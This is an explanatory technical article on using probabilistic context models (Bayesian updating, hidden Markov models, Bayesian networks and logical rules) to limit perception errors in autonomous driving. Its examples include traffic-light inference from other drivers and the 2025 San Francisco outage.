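# Using probabilistic context models to limit perception errors in autonomous driving

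## How context changes what a detection means

An autonomous car senses the road with cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software uses these measurements to identify objects such as a pedestrian at the kerb, a red light, a speed-limit sign or the edge of a lane. Machine-learned models, mostly neural networks, now do most of this work. Engineers train them on large collections of labelled examples, and they recognise most objects most of the time. But they can also miss a person or detect one who is not there, and no test programme can list beforehand all the scenes in which that will happen.

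Human drivers rarely identify an object by its appearance alone. A dim upright shape is probably a person if it is beside a zebra crossing, but probably a post if it is on the central reservation of a motorway. Engineers can give a car similar knowledge through an explicit probabilistic model, which combines the detector's output with expectations based on the map, the traffic rules, the usual shapes of objects or the behaviour of other drivers. The model can then override a result that is implausible in its context.

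Vehicle researchers use the word "context" broadly. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for all the relevant conditions that give meaning to a decision or constrain it, from lane geometry and weather to the driver's alertness, and describes stored maps as a source of priors. Perception needs only a narrower notion. A context cue is information, other than the direct sensor evidence for an object, that changes how likely the object is to be present.

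A probabilistic context model is meant to limit perception errors by preventing implausible detections from triggering the brakes directly. How well it does this depends on where the context comes from. Maps go out of date, and many context cues come from learned models, which may be used on roads unlike those in their training data. The calculation that combines a cue with a detection is short, so it is easy to trace how an error in the cue affects the result.

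### A detection as evidence

A pedestrian detector scores each part of the scene, and the software counts any score above a threshold set by the designers as a detection. How strongly a detection indicates a pedestrian depends on how often the detector reports one where a pedestrian is present and how often it reports one where nobody is there. If a detector reports a detection at 95% of the places with a pedestrian and at 5% of the places without one, a detection is 95/5 = 19 times as probable when a pedestrian is present as when nobody is there. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio of the detection.

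The likelihood ratio alone does not give the chance that a pedestrian is there. For that one also needs the prior, the probability given to a state of the world before the current sensor evidence counts. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs such updates, takes its simplest form in odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p):

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

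The posterior is the probability that results from combining the prior with the sensor evidence. Beside a busy crossing, the prior might be 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A detection that multiplies the odds by 19 raises them to 19 to 4, a probability of about 83%. On a quiet rural road, the prior might be 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. The same detection from the same detector raises them to 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%.

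Many people find the second result hard to believe, but counting cases makes it easier to understand. Among 100,000 such places on the rural road, 100 have a pedestrian, and the detector fires at 95 of them. It also fires at 5% of the 99,900 empty places, which adds 4,995 false alarms. So only 95 of the 5,090 detections are actual pedestrians.

The absence of a detection is also evidence. It is 19 times as likely when no pedestrian is present (95%) as when one is (5%), so it divides the odds of a pedestrian by 19. At the busy crossing, this lowers the probability from 20% to about 1.3%, which is still higher than the prior on the rural road.

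Developers often treat the score itself as a probability. This is accurate only if the score is well calibrated, so that a pedestrian is present in 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8. But calibration holds for a particular mix of places. Suppose the developers calibrated the detector on streets where a fifth of the places had a pedestrian, and a detection there scores 0.83. On the rural road the network receives a similar image and still returns 0.83, although a pedestrian is present in only 1.9% of such cases. The score contains the prior of its calibration data, and an engineer has to remove that prior before multiplying in one from a map, or context is counted twice. Dividing the odds of the score (4.75) by the odds in the calibration data (0.25) removes it and gives back the likelihood ratio of 19.

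A detector's likelihood ratio also varies with context. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera detectors and three lidar detectors on pedestrians in nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. The camera detectors' performance depended more on distance and apparent size, while the lidar detectors' performance depended more on the pedestrian's speed and attributes. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Cao, Jaber and colleagues ran one camera detector and one lidar detector on the same collection and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their figures give a lidar hit rate of 84% within 10 metres and 38% beyond 50 metres. If the false-alarm rate were 5% at both ranges, a missing detection within 10 metres would divide the odds that an object is present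 by about six. Beyond 50 metres it would divide them by only about one and a half, so an empty lidar result would be weak evidence that the road is clear.

### What a wrong prior does

The car's context model assigns the rural road a prior of 0.1%. Suppose the true rate at one spot is 5% because a footpath missing from the map comes out there. The table shows the results for the detector with a likelihood ratio of 19.

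| Prior | Probability after a detection | Probability after no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.28% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.005% |

After a detection, the correct probability at the footpath is 50%, but the model returns 1.9%. The model's prior odds are too low by a factor of about 53, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, its posterior odds are too low by the same factor. A better detector would not shrink this factor. With a likelihood ratio of 1,900, the model would return about 66% and the correct probability would be about 99%. Both are high enough to act on, but their odds would still differ by a factor of about 53.

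The planner, the software that chooses how to drive, determines whether the mistake has consequences on the road. A simple planner brakes when the posterior passes 50%. On the rural road it ignores every detection, which avoids 4,995 needless stops per 100,000 places but misses all 95 of the detected pedestrians. A more sensible planner takes into account how bad each mistake is. If its designers treat missing a person as 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, braking is the better choice once the odds of a pedestrian exceed 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%, so the car brakes at the rural road's 1.9%.

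Cost weighting therefore gives some protection against a wrong prior. With these numbers, the car brakes after a detection as long as the prior odds are above 1 to 19,000, so the 53-fold error at the footpath does no harm when the detector fires. But if the detector misses the pedestrian, the wrong prior also removes the protection that context would have given. The correct posterior would then be 0.28%, enough for this planner to slow the car on context alone, whereas the model's 0.005% lets the car drive on. Cost weighting also causes needless stops, which make up 98% of the stops after a detection on the rural road. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) count hard braking for a non-existent object as a safety risk when the car is moving fast and another is following it.

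If the prior is exactly zero, no number of detections can raise the probability, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. With a prior of 0.1%, three detections with unrelated errors would raise it to about 87%. A rule that pedestrians appear only at crosswalks sets a zero prior for the rest of the road, and an assumption close to this rule played a part in the fatal crash at Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

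Zero probabilities can also come from data. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2021) models how often a lidar system misses objects under various conditions, estimating each probability by dividing one count in the recordings by another. This standard method gives zero for any outcome that never occurred in the data under those conditions. The usual remedy is to treat the rate itself as uncertain. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system. In one worked example, a sensor that missed no pedestrian in 1,000 encounters gets a miss probability of 1/1002. Applied to a stretch of road where nobody has yet seen a pedestrian, the same approach would keep the prior probability of a pedestrian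 small but above zero.

### When the context is learned

So far the prior came from a stored number. Often a second learned model supplies it. Suppose a scene classifier labels the road as "motorway" or "street", and pedestrians have a prior of 0.00001 on motorways and 0.01 on streets. The classifier returns "motorway", and in validation 99% of such labels were right. The correct prior has to allow for the remaining 1%:

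0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

Nearly all of this comes from the second term, the small chance that the road is really a street. A system that takes the label as fact uses a prior of 0.00001, which is too low by a factor of 11 even before anything unusual has happened. After a detection, its posterior is 0.019%, too low for the planner with the 1,000-fold weighting to brake. With the correct prior, the posterior is 0.21%, and the car brakes.

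If the car then enters a region where only 80% of the "motorway" labels are right, the correct prior becomes 0.8 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.002, some 18 times as high as before. A system that still assumes 99% reliability keeps the old prior of 0.00011, so after a detection it computes a 0.21% probability that a person is there, when the correct figure is about 3.7%. A planner that weights a missed person only 100 times as heavily as a needless stop would drive on at 0.21% and brake at 3.7%. The system can't detect the error from this calculation alone, because the label and the stored 99% are the same as before.

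Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or validated a model and those in which the car uses it. An input is out of distribution if it comes from conditions that the data did not represent. Shift can make the motorway classifier less reliable in two ways. Scenes may look different because of unfamiliar barriers, snow on the markings or a new camera. Or they may look the same but occur in different proportions. If a classifier recognises 99% of motorways and mislabels 1% of streets as motorways, 99% of its "motorway" labels are correct when the car spends equal time on both. In a city where motorways make up 4% of the car's driving, only about 80% of those labels are correct, although the classifier performs on each kind of road exactly as it did in validation. The share of correct labels is a posterior probability, so it depends on the prior probability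 of each road type.

A cue can also be predictive only because it tends to occur with something else, and it becomes unreliable when the two no longer occur together. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) gives an example with invented but plausible probabilities. The detector misses fewer objects in bright scenes because these are mostly sunny, and it works better in sun than in rain or snow. Brightness by itself slightly harms detection. Brightening the camera image because of this correlation therefore raises the miss rate slightly, from 5.5% to 5.66%, while moving the image towards medium brightness, based on the causal effect, lowers it slightly, to 5.39%.

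### Sources that fail together

A car usually has several sensors and many successive images, and the quick way to combine their evidence is to multiply all the likelihood ratios. This is correct only under conditional independence, the assumption that the errors of different sources are unrelated once the true state is given. Two good detectors usually agree because the pedestrian really is there, which is consistent with this assumption. The assumption fails if their errors coincide more often than chance would produce.

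On the rural road, two detections from independent channels have a joint likelihood ratio of 19 × 19 = 361 and raise the probability from 0.1% to about 27%. If the second channel is a copy of the first, its detection adds nothing and the probability stays at 1.9%. Successive camera images are not independent either. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume for their estimates that images probably remain strongly correlated until the car has moved about a metre, and have little correlation left after ten metres. At 50 km/h and 30 images a second, the car moves less than half a metre between images, so ten detections in a row provide much less evidence than ten independent detections would.

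The stakes are higher for misses. Suppose two channels each miss 1 object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object about once in a million objects. If a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause, such as fog, that makes the other channel miss the same object, both fail on about 1 object in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

The favourable version of this calculation has strongly influenced the design of self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one safety-critical sensing error in a billion hours of driving. Proving this directly would take more than a billion hours of test driving, about what 3.3 million cars record in a year. They propose instead to build three sensing subsystems on different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. They assume that the probability of any two subsystems erring together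 is at most c times the product of their separate error probabilities, where c is a constant that equals 1 if the errors are fully independent. If each subsystem misses a dangerous situation with probability at most p, and falsely reports one with probability at most p, the majority vote errs with probability at most 6cp². Testing each subsystem on the order of 100,000 examples is then enough for a target of 10⁻⁹.

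Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption of independence by pointing to differences between the sensors. Radar copes with bad weather but can fail on irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite weakness. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it causes different types of error, making cameras miss objects and lidar detect phantom ones. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same argument for two subsystems that each fail with probability p, giving a joint failure probability of p². It adds that the traditional design, which merges all sensors into one channel, has overlapping fields of view but no independence. Werling and colleagues give an example in which three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, and a vote of two out of three triggers the brakes. If the sensors fail independently,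 the estimated failure probability of the vote is 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, a hundred times as much data.

Gottschalk and colleagues object that all of this rests on a quantity that nobody has measured well enough. They express dependence as the correlation ρ between the failures of two subsystems, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones. For small p the joint failure probability is then approximately

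ρp + p²

The second term is the independent case. The first term is larger once ρ exceeds p, and because p must be tiny in a safe system, even a small correlation is enough. Under the most favourable assumptions considered, directly proving that a car's perception is safer than human driving would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take about as many images as the direct test.

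Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how strongly failures correlate between neural networks, using small standard image sets of handwritten letters and everyday objects. Two networks with the same training data had failure correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Separate training data lowered them to between 0.57 and 0.66, while a different architecture made hardly any difference. To test whether the difficulty of the images explained the dependence, the group sorted the images into eight classes by how uncertain the networks were. In the most uncertain class the correlation fell to about 0.25, still too high for independence. In the most confident class it was close to 1, meaning that when one network failed, the other almost always did too. These are toy tasks with simple networks, and the group says the findings do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. When they imitated different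 sensors by viewing three-dimensional digits from several sides, the correlation fell further, but not enough to achieve the promised saving in test data.

Real sensors show a weaker dependence, but their misses are still not independent. This can be checked using figures from Cao and colleagues, though their paper does not make the comparison. The camera detector missed 53.6% of all labelled objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same object 21% of the time, but the observed share was 31%. For pedestrians, the expected share is 29% and the observed share was 37%. Distance explains part of the excess, since far objects are hard for both detectors, but between 10 and 30 metres both still missed 20%, where 13% would be expected under independence. The rates are this high because the count includes distant and half-hidden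 objects in single images and treats a badly placed box as a miss, so they do not directly measure how often a car would fail to detect someone in its path.

In the terms of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, these numbers correspond to a c between about 1.2 and 1.8, depending on distance. These low values should not be reassuring, because when two detectors each miss half of all objects, c cannot be much above 2 even if they always fail together. The measured correlation within 10 metres is about 0.16, and if it stayed the same in subsystems that each fail once in 100,000 cases, c would be about 16,000. The safety argument depends on whether correlation persists as detectors improve, which is still an open empirical question.

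Werling and colleagues drop the independence assumption after their introductory example, because radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes confuse stationary objects with the background. They treat the driving scenario as a common cause and estimate each sensor's performance separately for each scenario. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that methods for combining sensors often assume that sensors degrade independently, and that this assumption fails for calibration and software faults.

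The same test applies to context cues. A stored map has errors, but glare does not cause them, so the map and camera are unlikely to fail for the same reason at the same moment. A scene classifier that uses the same camera as the pedestrian detector does not have this independence. Low sun can hide the pedestrian and also wash out the kerbs and shop fronts that mark the road as a street. The system is then likely to miss the pedestrian and classify the street as a motorway, and each error makes the other look more credible.

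Engineers can write such dependencies down in a graphical model, a probability model drawn as a graph whose links show which variables depend directly on which. The best-known kind is the Bayesian network, which Judea Pearl devised in 1985, according to *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019). Its links are arrows that never form a loop, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it. The probability that all the variables take a particular set of values is the product of the matching table entries. Factor graphs, another kind of graphical model, have no arrows and attach a numerical weight to each group of linked variables.

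For the motorway example, the arrows run from the road type to the classifier's label, from the road type to the presence of a pedestrian, and from the pedestrian to the detection. A full probability table for these four yes-or-no variables would need 15 independent numbers, but the network needs only 7 because it leaves out some arrows. Each missing arrow is an assumption of conditional independence. To allow for low sun, the engineer adds a variable "glare" with arrows to both the label and the detection, which raises the count to 12. The model then no longer treats the label and the detection as independent evidence. It cannot correct for a common cause that nobody thought to include.

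### Three meanings of "bound"

An error bound is a stated limit on the size or probability of a perception error, together with the conditions under which the limit holds. Researchers use the term for at least three kinds of statement, which are easy to confuse.

The most common kind of guarantee limits an average over many situations. For example, "the detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians" is true of a detector that misses 1% by day and 41% by night, if a tenth of the driving is at night. If half the driving were at night, the same detector would miss 21% on average. Guarantees of coverage, the probability that a set of predicted values contains the true one, are normally averages too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the dependence on driving conditions explicit. They call a sensing system acceptable if, with at least a stated probability over a specified distribution of driving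 data, it leads to a driving decision at most slightly worse than the one perfect knowledge would give. They collect that data from human drivers and argue that a reasonable automated driving policy would change the distribution only slightly. If they are wrong, the bound applies to a different distribution from the one the car encounters.

A worst-case bound covers every case within stated conditions. For example, a bound might require the error in the estimated distance along the road to be at most 1 metre for any pedestrian within 50 metres. Werling and colleagues use this requirement to show that learned perception cannot guarantee such a bound. They write that intensive testing will always find violations, and that no amount of improvement can ensure the requirement holds under every new combination of circumstances. Worst-case bounds are therefore more common as conditional statements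 about the car's behaviour, such as "if the perception error stays within a given size, the car does not collide." This still requires evidence that the error stays within that size, and the available evidence is usually an average.

The remaining kind is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far an output can move when an input moves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use one for the planner, requiring that the value it assigns to an action change by at most L times the error in the measured positions. They show that whether this is realistic depends on the choice of units. A 5-metre error in the position of a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead is only about 3% of the distance, but if the error is sideways, it can move the vehicle from the verge into the car's own lane, changing the right action from driving on to braking hard. The same error is large when measured in lane widths, which makes the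 bound reasonable.

Bayes' rule also satisfies a bound of this kind. With a likelihood ratio of 19, the posterior probability changes by at most 19 times as much as the prior probability. That limits the effect of small mistakes, such as a prior of 0.1% where 0.11% would be right, but it does not make the prior correct. At the unmapped footpath, the prior is 4.9 percentage points too low and the posterior is 48 points too low, which is still within the bound.

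## Inferring a traffic light's colour from other drivers

Traffic lights suit an explicit probability model well because they have few states, regulations fix the order of those states, and all the drivers at a junction respond to the same set of lights. When low sun hides the lamps, a human driver can see the cars alongside move off and infer that the light has turned green. *Agent-Aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Parr, Khatri and colleagues, 2021) puts this inference into a model that combines a learned light detector with the movements of other cars. This model extends a simpler one that uses only the order of the colours.

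### The order of the colours

A hidden Markov model (HMM) tracks something that changes from state to state but that nobody observes directly. Here the hidden state is the true colour of the light, and the observations are the detector's outputs. The engineer supplies a probability for every change of colour from one image to the next, and a probability for every detector output given every true colour. With each new image, the software carries the old probabilities forward through the possible changes and then updates them by Bayes' rule:

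new probability of colour j ∝ evidence for colour j × Σᵢ (old probability of colour i × chance that i changes to j)

Dividing the results by their total makes them add up to 1.

Suppose the light is known to be red and has a 1% chance of turning green by the next image. The detector reports the right colour in 92% of images and each of the two wrong colours in 4%, so a "green" report has a likelihood ratio of 23 for green over red. One such report raises the probability of green to about 19%, and the output stays red. A second in the next image raises it to about 85%, and the output changes to green. A "yellow" report has far less effect, because North American lights do not go from red to yellow. If the engineer sets the probability of that change to one in a million, a single "yellow" report leaves the probability of yellow at about 0.002%.

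The University of Toronto's self-driving car uses a filter of this kind, which Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023) describe in *aUToLights*. A neural network finds lights in the images from two forward-facing cameras, and a stored map helps match each detection to a physical light. Each type of signal has its own HMM and legal sequence. The evidence for each state comes from the network's confidence scores, corrected using a table of how often the network confuses one state with another. The team tested the system on about 10,000 images from a closed track in Ontario and a test facility in Michigan. Tracking and filtering together raised the share of correctly classified lights from 92.8% to 96.0%. These figures include lights that the cameras could not see, whose true colour the team knew from the programmed sequence.

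One step in this filter raises the problem of priors hidden in calibration data. When the team converts its confusion table into evidence, it assumes that all states are equally common, but its images contain about seven times as many red three-lamp signals as yellow ones. Unless the team balanced the counts first, some of that imbalance remains in the evidence.

Newer systems often smooth the output in other ways. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives several consecutive images to one neural network, which learns the smoothing from data. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) scores the results of the last three images so that recent and safety-critical colours dominate. An advantage of an HMM is that an engineer can read and check its legal sequence of colours.

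But an HMM can bridge only short gaps. While the light is out of sight, the software can only carry the old probabilities forward. With the 1% chance above, the probability that a light known to be red is still red falls to about one half after 70 images, or seven seconds at ten images a second. The Toronto system discards the colour after 15 images without a detection.

### A network of lights and cars

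Parr and colleagues include the other cars by using a dynamic Bayesian network, a Bayesian network with a copy of its variables for each moment and arrows from one moment to the next. Its central variable is a pair of colours, one for the car's own direction of travel and one for the crossing direction. Three colours for each direction give nine pairs, and those that no working junction displays, such as green with green, have a probability of zero. From one moment to the next, the pair usually stays the same, with a small chance of moving to the next pair in the sequence and a near-zero chance of any other change.

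The state of each other car combines what it is doing (waiting at the junction, turning left, driving straight on or turning right) with its speed (zero, low at 1 to 5 m/s, or high), which makes 12 combinations. A driver model gives the probability of each combination of steering and pedal use, given the car's state and the lights. The modelled drivers behave somewhat randomly but mostly obey the signals. A simple physical model then gives the car's next position and speed.

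Suppose that glare keeps an autonomous car's camera from seeing any lamp, and that only two pairs of colours are possible, "own green, crossing red" and "own red, crossing green", with equal probability. A car on the crossing road then drives through at speed. If drivers do this 40 times as often on green as on red, the probability that the crossing light is green, and therefore that the autonomous car's own light is red, rises to about 98%. A second car doing the same would multiply the odds by 40 again, provided that the two drivers act independently given the colours.

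That proviso also keeps the computation small. Five cars with 12 states each have 248,832 joint states, and every further car multiplies the number by 12. If the cars affect one another only through the lights, the software can treat each car separately and combine the results at the light. It does so by message passing on a factor graph. Each variable passes to its neighbours a short list of numbers, one for each value the neighbour can take, which summarises the evidence on its side of the graph. For t time steps, n cars and variables with at most k values, the work grows as

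t × n × k²

so twice as many cars need twice as much work. In the group's own runs, each additional car added about 40 milliseconds.

Message passing is exact on a tree, a graph in which only one path connects any two variables, and Parr and colleagues call this calculation exact for that reason. Their graph is a tree if the observer knows every car's position and speed for certain, but their model treats both as uncertain. This adds a second path between successive light states, through the car's action and its next position. Message passing on a graph with such loops is generally approximate.

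### The test on 21 junctions

The group tested the model on 21 recordings from Argoverse, a public collection of driving data. It picked challenging scenes at four-way junctions and labelled the lights' true colours by hand. The recordings contain 3,762 frames at ten a second, or a little over six minutes. The group had trained its light detector, a neural network, on another collection that lacked night scenes and horizontal lights, and the detector did poorly on the few test scenes with these features. The other cars' positions came from the dataset's ground-truth annotations, so the test did not include the errors a live vehicle tracker would make.

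The group removed some of the traffic light observations to simulate obstructions and compared the full model with an HMM that ignored the other cars. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the most probable colour was correct.

| Light observations removed | With other cars | HMM alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 88.1 |
| First 20% | 86.4 | 76.9 |
| First 40% | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| First 60% | 80.0 | 51.7 |
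| First 80% | 75.4 | 40.5 |
| Last 40% | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| Last 80% | 81.9 | 67.6 |
| 80%, at random moments | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| All | 74.0 | not reported |

Other cars help most when the light is hidden from the start, because the HMM then has no earlier colour to carry forward. Losing sight of the light at the end does less harm, since lights rarely change. Random gaps hardly matter because the next view of the light usually comes within a second.

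In one recording, glare hid the light from the detector for the first nine seconds. The light turned green after two seconds, the first driver reacted two seconds later, and the HMM's estimate changed after a further delay. A car that relied on the HMM would have kept waiting until then. This delay is harmless when a light turns green, but when a light turns red, a car that updates its estimate only after other drivers brake may already be in the junction.

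Parr and colleagues claim that, because of how they built the network, adding cars can only improve the estimate. In two rows of the table, however, the estimate was less accurate with the cars. With random gaps of 80%, the HMM leads by one percentage point, which is about as large as the uncertainty over the five trials. With the last 40% removed, it leads by two points. That is about 75 frames, or seven and a half seconds of driving, so one or two badly judged light changes could account for it. The HMM's own results vary by as much. It scored 88.5% without the last 40% of its observations but 86.4% without the last 20%, when it had more information. These two rows don't prove that adding the cars did harm, but they don't support the claim that it can only help.

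The claim is correct if every probability in the network is right. More evidence then cannot lower the accuracy on average, although it can still mislead in a particular case. If the driver model is wrong, it can lower even the average accuracy. Suppose the model treats a stationary vehicle at the stop line as nine times as probable on red as on green, but on one street delivery vans stop there whatever the colour. A stopped van then raises the estimated probability of red from 50% to 90%, when it should stay at 50%.

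### What 74% means for safety

The model inferred the correct colour in 74% of frames when every view of the light was removed. This is an average over 21 selected scenes, so the error rate at a particular junction could be higher. The average also counts all mistakes equally, although mistaking a red light for green can cause a crash and the reverse error delays the car by a few seconds.

The table also suggests that the figure may be weak evidence of the model's ability. The HMM's accuracy falls by about 12 points for each further fifth of the recording hidden from the start, which would leave it at about 29% with everything hidden. Parr and colleagues report that the HMM predicts red throughout in that case. If the extrapolation holds, the light was red in only about 29% of the frames, and a program that always answered "green" might have been right in nearly 70%. Its accuracy would be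 within a few points of the model's, even though a car relying on it would have run every red light.

A planner needs the model's probability that the light is red, as well as its best guess at the colour. If running a red light gets the same 1,000-fold weight as missing a pedestrian, the car should enter only when the probability of red is below about 0.1%. If "green" answers were wrong as often as the model's answers in general, the probability of red after a "green" answer would be 26%. The model may give a probability as low as 0.1% at some moments, such as when three cars in the next lane have just driven off. But the test did not check calibration, so it is unknown whether that estimate would be accurate.

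Other drivers' behaviour is more useful as a supplement to the camera than alone. Glare on the lamps does not affect a lidar measurement of a car on the crossing road, so the two sources are unlikely to fail together. However, both rely on the map that assigns lights to lanes, and an error in it could make both wrong.

### Numbers set by hand

Parr and colleagues set the accuracy of the light detector at 92% and that of the car observations at 95%. The 92% figure was probably too high for these scenes. Smoothing should raise the accuracy of a detector with independent errors, but in the test the HMM reached only 88.1% with nothing removed. Some of the shortfall may come from frames in which the detector found no light.

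Using a fixed accuracy also means treating successive images as independent, which they are not. At 30 images a second, the detector can make five wrong reports in a row in a sixth of a second. With the likelihood ratio of 23, those reports together favour the wrong colour by 23⁵, or about 6.4 million to 1. Hardly any number of drivers obeying the light could then outweigh them.

The cars also have to be independent of one another. A car in the middle of a queue stands still because of the car in front, whatever colour the light is, so the group removes cars whose way is blocked, as well as cars that interact with a pedestrian. But the software has to detect the interaction. If a driver stopped on green for a pedestrian hidden from the sensors, the car would still count as evidence for red. In heavy traffic few cars remain after the removals, and an empty street at night has none. With no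 cars, the model reduces to the HMM.

Drivers' habits also differ between places. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,282 hours of driving recorded in four cities and mentions Pittsburgh's local customs about who goes first at left turns. A driver model from another city would misread such a turn. Engineers could fit the model to local recordings, but the result would depend on how the traffic lights in those recordings were labelled.

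### Recovering signals from recorded traffic

Recent work mostly infers signal colours from traffic to label recordings. For their dataset, Karnchanachari and colleagues label a light as green if vehicles are moving through the junction in the direction it controls, and as red if vehicles on the approach are slowing or standing. *SVBRD-LLM* (2025), a method for recognising automated vehicles by their behaviour, uses similar rules because its camera does not show the lamps clearly. It applies them to the car nearest the stop line and combines the results from several such cars by voting.

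*Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed version. In that dataset, 71.7% of the signal states were missing or unknown. The method estimates the state at each moment from the speed and acceleration of the cars up to one second before and after it. A car on the road cannot do this, because it has no data from the next second. The method then chooses the closest match among the legal combinations of green lights. A standard four-way junction with separate left turns has ten of these, which describe the signals in more detail than the pairs used by Parr and colleagues. The method outputs a single colour for each light, with no probability distribution.

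In a simulation of one junction in Michigan, this procedure found the right colour in 96% to 98% of cases. Yan and colleagues also used that simulation to choose the method's thresholds, so these figures may overstate its accuracy. They did not know the true colours in the real recordings, so they counted apparent red-light violations instead. The share of scenes with at least one violation fell from 15.7% to 2.9%. This drop shows that the old labels were often wrong, but it is weak evidence that the new ones are right, because the method chooses colours that fit the cars' movements, and fewer violations only show that they fit. If a driver really did run a red light, the method may wrongly label the light green.

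If a learned driver model replaces a hand-set one, and its training labels assume that drivers obey the lights, it would underestimate how often drivers ignore them. It would then give too high a likelihood ratio to each moving car, and the error would be greatest on roads where people often ignore the lights.

### Dark, flashing and arrow signals

Every state in the network of Parr and colleagues is a combination of red, yellow and green. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among these states, so even an unlit signal is assigned one of those colours. If the power fails and drivers take turns, the most probable state when a crossing car goes is "crossing green, own red". When the car alongside goes, the result may switch to "own green". A planner that acted on this would drive through the intersection without stopping.

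If the model gives even a small prior probability to the signal being dark, a few observations can make that state likely. Suppose the prior is 1 in 10,000, and cars from the two directions are 500 times as likely to alternate within a few seconds at a dark signal as at a working one. After one alternation the probability of a dark signal is about 5%, and after two it is about 96%. Without a dark state in the model, the same observations only move probability back and forth between red and green.

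Arrows cause a similar error. If the car in the next lane turns left on a green arrow while the light for straight-on traffic is red, the model may count the turn as evidence that the straight-on light is green. *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026) therefore predicts a separate signal for each manoeuvre. *CASCADE* (2026), a driving dataset, records the colour and shape of each signal head and whether it is fixed, flashing or off. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists flashing, arrow and "off/unknown" among the states that recognition systems now report.

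In the Toronto system, the "off" class represents only the dark phase of a flashing yellow arrow, because the data contain no other unlit signals. The HMM does not handle flashing. A separate rule classifies a light as flashing if the shares of recent images showing it lit and unlit are within set limits. The delay before this rule can give a result caused 195 of the errors in the test. The rule does not cover a signal that stays dark.

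On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The account does not describe the perception model behind this behaviour. Cars sometimes ask staff for a confirmation check before they proceed. These checks, introduced early in Waymo's deployment, had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

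Stopping when in doubt was not safe either. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reported cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (Mass Transit, 2026) reported that the city's mayor told Waymo's chief executive in a message that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.

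Waymo is responding by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This context cue raises the prior for a dark signal. If an "unlit" report has a likelihood ratio of 100 and the prior on an ordinary day is 1 in 10,000, the report raises the probability of a dark signal to only about 1%, so asking for confirmation is reasonable. In a district where a third of the signals have lost power, the same report raises it to 98%. At some junctions that day, police were directing traffic by hand. An officer's signals override the four-way-stop rule, so even a model with a state for dark lights would have needed another state for the officer.

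## Checking road signs and road scenes against logical rules

Road signs follow rules about appearance. In Germany and the United States, a stop sign is a red octagon, and no other common sign has that shape. A neural network that classifies signs may make little use of the shape, and a few well-placed stickers can cause it to misread a stop sign even though any driver can still see the octagon. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) proposes KEMLP, a probability model that also takes the sign's shape into account.

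### From an octagon to a stop sign

KEMLP uses an ordinary sign classifier as its main model and adds weaker auxiliary models that each detect one feature, such as an octagonal border or the number 50. Logical rules connect these features to the signs. In a permissive rule the feature implies the sign, as in "octagon implies stop sign", while in a preventative rule the sign implies the feature, as in "stop sign implies octagon". The answer "no stop sign" breaks the permissive rule if there is an octagon, and the answer "stop sign" breaks the preventative rule if there is none. Some features support only a preventative rule. For example, a no-vehicles sign must have a round red border, but speed limit signs have one too, so the border alone does not identify it.

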